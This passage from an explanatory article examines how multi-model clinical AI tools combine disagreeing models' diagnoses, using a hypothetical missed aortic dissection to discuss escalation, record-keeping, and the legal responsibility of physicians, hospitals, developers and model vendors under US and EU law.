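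According to the trial's registration page on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light was based on how confident Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated themselves in the recommendation. It was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if all three were 100% confident, and orange in between. Of these studies, this trial comes closest to testing whether a signal from several models helps physicians. But the physicians received the benchmark accuracy and the light together, so we don't know which helped. Half of the recommendations were also wrong, which makes a warning more useful than it would be with a more accurate tool.

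An average can also hide strong disagreement. Suppose two models in the chest pain tool are 95% confident in "heart attack" and the third is only 35% confident. The average is 75%, the same as if all three were 75% confident. An orange light also wouldn't show the physician which other disease to look for. The words "aortic dissection" would take up little more space and suggest an immediate next step.

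When models disagree, the software can escalate the case by requiring someone else to review it, instead of leaving the physician to interpret the disagreement. Vedadi and colleagues describe a related system in India, where a chatbot for community health workers passes questions it cannot answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. None of the trials described here tested escalation when several models disagree, but the earlier example of three models that are each wrong 20% of the time shows its limits.

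| Cases that defeat all three models | Cases escalated | Wrong majority answers escalated |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48% | 92% |
| 9% | 29% | 28% |
| 15% | 14% | 5% |

If the models' errors were independent, escalation would send almost every wrong majority answer to a senior physician, who would have to review nearly half of all cases. As the models share more errors, the physician reviews fewer cases but also sees a smaller share of the wrong majority answers. In the last row, 95% of these answers are unanimous and never trigger a review. To find shared errors, physicians would also have to review a random sample of unanimous cases.

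The man with the torn aorta is lucky that the third model disagreed. Escalation would still not help him if the senior physician only read the nurse's notes over the phone and sided with the majority of the models. Under a better rule, the night physician would examine him for signs of dissection and consider a scan before giving blood thinners, and would call the senior physician at the same time.

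## Who answers for a wrong recommendation

Suppose the night physician accepts the tool's diagnosis of a heart attack and orders blood thinners, and the man dies of the tear in his aorta. His widow asks the hospital who is responsible. Her question could mean four different things, and a different person may be responsible under each meaning.

Causal responsibility concerns what brought about the death. The two wrong replies, the vote and the order for blood thinners all contributed. The nurse who correctly gave the drug the physician had ordered also contributed, so a person can be part of the cause without having done anything wrong.

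Professional accountability means answering to colleagues and a licensing board for the quality of one's work. A board can discipline a physician for carelessness that hurt nobody, but it has no power over a software company.

Legal liability means a court can order someone to pay for the harm. It can fall on a party that made no mistake itself, as when a hospital pays for an employee's negligence.

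The duty to explain requires someone to find out what happened and tell the widow, whether or not anyone was at fault. The physician cannot do this alone, because the third model's reply was never displayed. The hospital is the natural choice, but it may need the developer's logs.

### The clinician

The traditional answer is that the clinician is responsible, for three reasons:

1. The clinician decides on the treatment.
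2. The clinician can override the tool.
3. The clinician holds a licence, which tells patients that this person is competent to make such decisions.

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American physicians, adopted guidance in 2024 that holds physicians responsible for how they respond to an AI tool's recommendations. The federation also expects them to be able to give a reason for following one. Medical Economics reports that a speaker on a panel of the American Medical Association, the country's largest physicians' group, told doctors they were "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes". The speaker also wanted laws requiring developers to disclose what their tools can and cannot do.

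A multi-model tool complicates each of the three reasons. The developer had made part of the decision before the man arrived, because its voting rule hid any warning of dissection that came from only one model. But the physician made the later decision about blood thinners and could have read the nurse's note about the man's back, so the hidden warning does not excuse overlooking that symptom.

A physician also needs a reason to override a tool, and the screen did not show the best one. In this case the physician had another reason, something suspicious in the notes, and could have ordered a scan without first deciding that the tool was wrong. Without it, the power to override would have been much less useful.

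A physician's licence certifies medical skill, not the ability to judge how three models err together. Physicians also rely on blood tests whose chemistry they could not explain, but a laboratory can usually state how often its test is wrong, and the test does not change overnight because a supplier has updated a model.

The clinician should therefore be held to what a careful physician would have done with the information available, which here includes examining the man. It would be unfair to hold the clinician responsible for a reply they could not have seen.

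People consistently regard physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, according to Johns Hopkins researchers cited in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). Their explanation is that the clinician appears to control the technology, so "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator".

### The tool maker

The developer chose to combine the three models' replies by vote and designed the screen, and only the developer can compare those replies across thousands of patients. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that the AMA wants accountability to rest with whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. By that standard, the developer should answer for the discarded warning.

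The organization that combined the models chose to do so. Although it trained none of them and cannot know why two of them missed the dissection, it could have tested how the combination behaved when one model named a dangerous disease and the others did not.

The developer could also point out that it sold the tool as support for a physician who makes the final decision. But a company that relies on a human check to make its product safe has to give the person doing it what they need.

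A more serious worry is that liability could make the tools worse. If developers had to pay for every missed dissection but not for unnecessary scans, they would have good reason to warn about everything. A court could reduce this danger by asking whether the developer had tested its rule for merging the models' replies and had a sound reason for it, instead of judging the rule by one death. This test is lenient, but a developer that had never considered how the rule treats a minority reply would still fail it.

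### The hospital

The hospital bought the tool, put it in the emergency department and decided how many patients each physician would see. It may also have required staff to use the tool. In November 2026 the AMA called for laws to protect physicians from liability when they use a product as intended and it injures a patient (Bettelheim, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, 2026). The AMA also wants organisations that require the use of a specific product to be responsible for that product's harmful errors. This seems fair, at least for the tool's own errors, since a physician who had no choice about using it did not accept its risks.

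Hospitals reply that they have difficulty finding flaws because they cannot see inside these systems. They are right about the models, but the hospital can see the night physician's workload. It also needed no technical knowledge to ask, before signing the contract, what the tool does when one model disagrees with the others.

Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told an audience in October 2026 that in most American states the provider is liable when something goes wrong. Tanner also quotes him describing a "standoff" between health systems and frontier laboratories over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. Anderson saw a possible sign of change in Utah, which was considering shared liability. Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, has taken out malpractice insurance.

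### The model vendors

Two vendors supplied models that gave the wrong diagnosis. They know more than anyone else about how they trained those models, and they can probably afford to pay compensation. Yet neither vendor knew that its model's reply would be one vote in three. The same reply might have done no harm if the tool had shown it next to the third model's answer, "aortic dissection". A wrong answer does not prove that a model is defective, just as a wrong diagnosis does not prove that a physician was careless.

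These points are a weaker defence for a vendor that advertised its model for clinical work, or that knew of a relevant weakness and kept quiet. They are almost no defence if the vendor changed the model without notice and the change caused the error, because nobody else could have known about it. It makes sense for vendors to answer for what they told the developer and what they changed, and for the developer to answer for the medical use of the replies.

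The third vendor owes no apology, since its model was right, but it may still have to help explain the death, for instance by confirming which version of the model produced the reply.

### When every party has a defence

Writing about public officials in 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. The chest pain case fits this description well.

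| Party | Contribution | Defence | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Ordered blood thinners | The tool gave no hint of dissection | Examine the man and order a scan |
| Hospital | Put the tool on the night shift | Its tests showed good average accuracy | Insist that the screen show disagreement |
| Tool maker | Discarded the minority reply | A vote causes fewer false alarms | Make an exception for deadly diseases |
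| First and second vendors | Supplied models that were wrong | The models were not built for diagnosis | Perhaps nothing at a reasonable cost |
| Third vendor | Supplied a model that was right | It made no error | Nothing |

None of these contributions alone would have killed the man. Abtahi and colleagues mention the "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly be blamed for harm that an AI system causes. The table suggests that the gap here is small. Three of the parties could have prevented the death with little effort, and each had a reason to leave it to another.

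Under the usual legal test of causation, a party's contribution caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In a two-to-one vote, each wrong reply passes this test, because the majority would have switched if either of the first two models had answered "aortic dissection". If all three models had answered "heart attack", correcting any one of them would still have left a majority of two for the wrong diagnosis. No single vendor's reply would have made a difference, so every vendor would have had a better defence even though the models had performed worse.

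Courts can get round this by treating a contribution as a cause if it was part of a combination that was enough to produce the harm. Some legal systems also let the victim collect the full sum from any liable party, which must then recover the others' shares. The widow then doesn't have to work out each party's share, but many American states have limited this rule. Neither solution gives her an explanation, so the hospital and the developer should agree in advance who will investigate a death and who must hand over records.

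### American malpractice and product liability law

In a malpractice case, the patient or family has to prove that the physician owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, explain that the standard of care has moved from what physicians customarily did towards what a competent physician would do in the circumstances, with the knowledge and resources available. A jury usually decides after hearing experts hired by each side.

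Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) raises the possibility that the standard of reasonable care will eventually include using AI. A physician could then be negligent for not using it. The AMA lists liability for both using AI and not using it among the questions for state lawmakers.

Under product liability law, the widow could argue that the developer's tool had a defective design because a reasonable alternative would have been safer. A line on the screen reading "Aortic dissection: one model" would have cost little to add. She could also argue that the developer failed to warn of a known danger. For medical products, American courts generally require the maker to warn the physician, not the patient, so a clear warning in the manual about minority replies might protect the developer. Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product.

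A company that supplies a part is generally liable if the part was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial role in building it into a product that became defective as a result. Under this rule, a vendor that only sells access to a general model would probably avoid liability, but one whose engineers helped write the chest pain tool's prompts might not. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies, and against Google as an alleged component maker. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether either company was liable.

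Of the few court decisions on medical AI, the most relevant is a wrongful death case over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, which reached Alabama's supreme court in 2023. Bettelheim reports that the developer was not liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The chest pain tool's developer would surely rely on that case. But it is only one state's decision, and a court might rule differently on a tool that removed a correct diagnosis before the doctor could consider it. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does.

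### Discrimination rules and state laws

A federal rule finalised in 2024, based on Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, also requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms, according to the AMA, which opposed the provision. The rule is aimed at care providers, not model vendors. A hospital using the chest pain tool would have to test the merged recommendation, for instance by changing only the patient's race in a set of old cases. Testing each model separately could miss a difference that appears only when the other two models disagree.

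State laws address smaller parts of the problem. California bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. None of the parties in the chest pain case could blame the software, but the law does not divide the blame among them. Texas lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell patients about it. Another California law requires a notice on clinical messages that generative AI has written for patients, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed them. The Texas law and the second California law rely on review as a safeguard, but a clinician can satisfy either review requirement with a hurried signature.

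### How mock jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

Most malpractice cases end in private settlements, so researchers have studied hypothetical ones. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge radiologists who had missed an abnormality (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). The table gives the results for a missed brain bleed.

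| What participants learned about AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

In a second case, about a missed lung cancer, 79% sided with the patient when AI had found the cancer. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of each case, so the AI's result alone changed the verdict.

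The same group later tested whether the radiologist's routine affects perceived liability. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who rejected a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the warning, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after (Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*). Having the night physician commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output may therefore offer some legal protection, whether or not it improves accuracy.

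The pattern is more complicated for treatment advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a scenario in which a physician accepted or rejected an AI recommendation and the patient was then harmed. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians stood in for the court-appointed experts whose opinions often decide malpractice cases in Germany. The patient had ovarian cancer, and the AI recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy.

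When the AI recommended standard care, Americans rated the reasonableness of accepting the advice at 5.45 out of 7 and of rejecting it at 4.74. German physicians' ratings were 6.03 for accepting and 5.31 for rejecting. When the AI recommended non-standard care, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting the advice similarly. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law does not necessarily discourage doctors from following AI.

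Hospitals want physicians to reject bad AI advice, but a physician who wrongly rejects advice may face a harsher jury than one who had no AI tool. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, thinks this pushes radiologists to agree with AI and order more follow-up tests. Participants read short written cases instead of sitting through a trial, so the percentages are a poor forecast of real verdicts. The direction of the effect is more believable because it appeared in several studies.

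None of these experiments involved models that disagreed. If the widow's lawyer found "aortic dissection" in the log, jurors would learn that an AI had caught what the physician missed, and they might punish the physician even though the reply was hidden from the physician. Displaying the disagreement would remove that unfairness, but a physician who saw the warning and still treated a heart attack would look much worse in court. Physicians might respond by scanning every patient for whom one model mentioned dissection, which could be sensible for this disease but would be wasteful for milder ones. Judging by Bernstein's results, telling jurors how often such lone warnings are wrong would probably help, but a developer can supply that figure only if it has measured it.

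### Contracts that move the cost

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. It can determine who pays in the end, but it usually cannot stop a patient from suing, because the patient did not sign the contract.

Suppose a court awards the widow $2 million. The hospital pays the developer $150,000 a year, and their contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. If the court orders the hospital to pay, the hospital can recover at most $150,000 from the developer. If the court orders the developer to pay and the hospital has promised to indemnify it for all clinical use, the hospital has to reimburse the full $2 million. The developer's contracts with its three vendors may well contain similar limits, so the vendors could pay the least even though they have the most money.

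In October 2026 the AMA published a framework that gives physicians, developers and health systems separate responsibilities (Vaidya, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, 2026). It also challenges vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, 2026). An opinion article on KevinMD (2026) argues that terms placing all the risk of a model's mistakes on a clinician's licence destroy trust in the vendor, and that successful companies will offer clear performance claims and "real indemnification". The AMA also demands that AI companies carry adequate insurance, which matters because a small start-up's promise of indemnification is worth little if the company cannot pay.

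According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, vendors may refuse a broad indemnity, especially where they use a provider's data to improve models for other customers. The firm also advises that indemnity clauses should expressly cover claims of algorithmic bias. For a multi-model tool, a hospital should also ask the developer to cover harm caused by the merging step or by a model change the developer did not announce, because the developer has much more control over both than the hospital does.

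### The European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Unlike the 1985 directive it replaces, it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the harm. They do not have to prove that the maker was careless.

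Most families would be unable to prove a defect inside three language models, so once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either one excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. A developer that kept no record of its models' replies would take a considerable risk.

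The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the whole product, and the victim can claim the full amount from either. A component maker is exempt if the fault lies in the design of the product that contains the component. The first two vendors would claim this exemption, arguing that the fault lay in the vote. The developer would answer that the vote could not have failed if the two models had been right. The outcome may depend on whether a court considers an ordinary misdiagnosis by a general-purpose model a defect, and no court has ruled on that yet.

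Makers also remain liable for defects caused by updates under their control, including updates by others that they authorised or consented to. A developer that lets a vendor replace a model at will has arguably consented to the replacement. The directive bars contracts from excluding or limiting a maker's liability to the victim, although companies can still divide the cost among themselves.

Claims against the physician or the hospital for poor care fall under national negligence law instead. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made fault easier to prove when AI was involved, but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. In Germany, for example, the patient generally still has to prove negligence. As a result, a European patient may find it easier to recover money from a tool's developer than from the hospital that misused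 it.

### Records that would let an investigator reconstruct the decision

An investigator has to be able to follow the case from the nurse's notes to the order for blood thinners. Six records would make this possible.

| Record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Exact model versions and settings | Whether the configuration had changed since the hospital tested it |
| The notes and full prompts sent to each model | Whether every model received the words about the man's back |
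| Each model's reply, stored before merging | Which models were wrong |
| The merging rule, or the merging model's prompt and reply | How "heart attack" won |
| The screen as it appeared, with the time | What the physician knew, and when |
| The physician's findings, orders and reasons | Whether the tool changed the plan |

The models' replies need to be stored because the models may answer differently if the case is run again, or may no longer be available. The patient's notes need a time stamp too, because staff may add to them later. If a nurse recorded the patient's back pain an hour after the tool ran, the models could not have used that information.

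Abtahi and colleagues would also attach provenance to each reply, such as the model's known limitations and the population whose data trained it. That could help an investigator decide whether a mistake was foreseeable. But the developer will often have little to record for commercial frontier models.

Hospitals may hesitate to keep such detailed records because a log that can be used to explain a patient's death can also cause the hospital to lose a lawsuit. This is a reason for lawmakers to require the records instead of leaving the choice to the parties that might have to pay damages. Physicians may also dislike having their time on each screen recorded, which hospitals can address by restricting who may use the records and for what purpose.

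### An experiment in automatic blame

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether better records lead to fairer attribution in *Reverse Physician-AI Relationship*. Their language model, DxDirector-7B, leads the diagnosis and prompts a physician only for steps it cannot do, such as an examination or a blood test. It lists each step, marks whether the model or the physician supplied it, and attaches medical literature to the model's steps.

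The researchers took 1,500 cases that all the models in the comparison had diagnosed correctly. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite randomly chosen steps to be false and lead to a wrong diagnosis. The false step could belong to the model, the physician or both. An agent based on GPT-4o then read the record and decided who had caused the error.

The other models' records mixed the physician's and the model's contributions together. Using these records, the agent correctly attributed 78% to 81% of the physicians' errors but only 49% to 53% of the models'. When it attributed an error to the physician, it was right only 60% to 62% of the time. With DxDirector's records, Xu and colleagues report higher accuracy and no such bias against physicians. The chest pain tool's developer could copy the labelling with little effort.

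The experiment differed greatly from a real inquiry. The researchers planted the errors, so they knew the right answer, and a false statement in the record is easier to find than a question that nobody asked. Another GPT-4o agent stood in for the physicians by looking up facts in the case file. There was no hospital, no merging step and no second vendor. Most importantly, the agent established only causal responsibility, meaning where an error entered the record. In the chest pain case, it might correctly trace the error to the first two models, but this would not settle whether the developer should have shown the third model's reply or whether the physician should have examined the man.

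### The widow's claims

In the United States, the widow's lawyer would probably start with the physician and the hospital. An expert could testify that sudden chest pain going through to the back should make any emergency physician consider aortic dissection. The tool's answer would be a partial excuse at best. The widow would also have to show that her husband would probably have survived with a prompt scan and surgery. If the hospital employed the physician, it would normally have to pay for the physician's negligence. It could also be liable for its own negligence if it had never asked how the tool handled disagreement among its models.

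The claim against the developer would depend on the design of the screen. The log would be her best evidence, because it would show that the tool produced the right diagnosis and discarded it. The developer would point to its licence terms and the physician's freedom to order a scan. A jury could reasonably blame both the developer and the physician. Claims against the first two vendors would be much harder unless one of them had changed its model without notice or promised more than it could deliver. She would have no real claim against the third vendor.

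If the man had died in Paris and the developer had put the tool on the market after the new directive took effect, the widow would have more reason to sue the developer first. She would not need to prove that the developer was careless, and a court could order it to produce the log. Her claims against the physician and the hospital would still depend on French negligence law.

Either case could take years, and a settlement might keep the log private. The hospital could tell her much sooner that one of the three models had produced the right diagnosis and that the tool had not displayed it. The other hospitals using the tool would also need to know.
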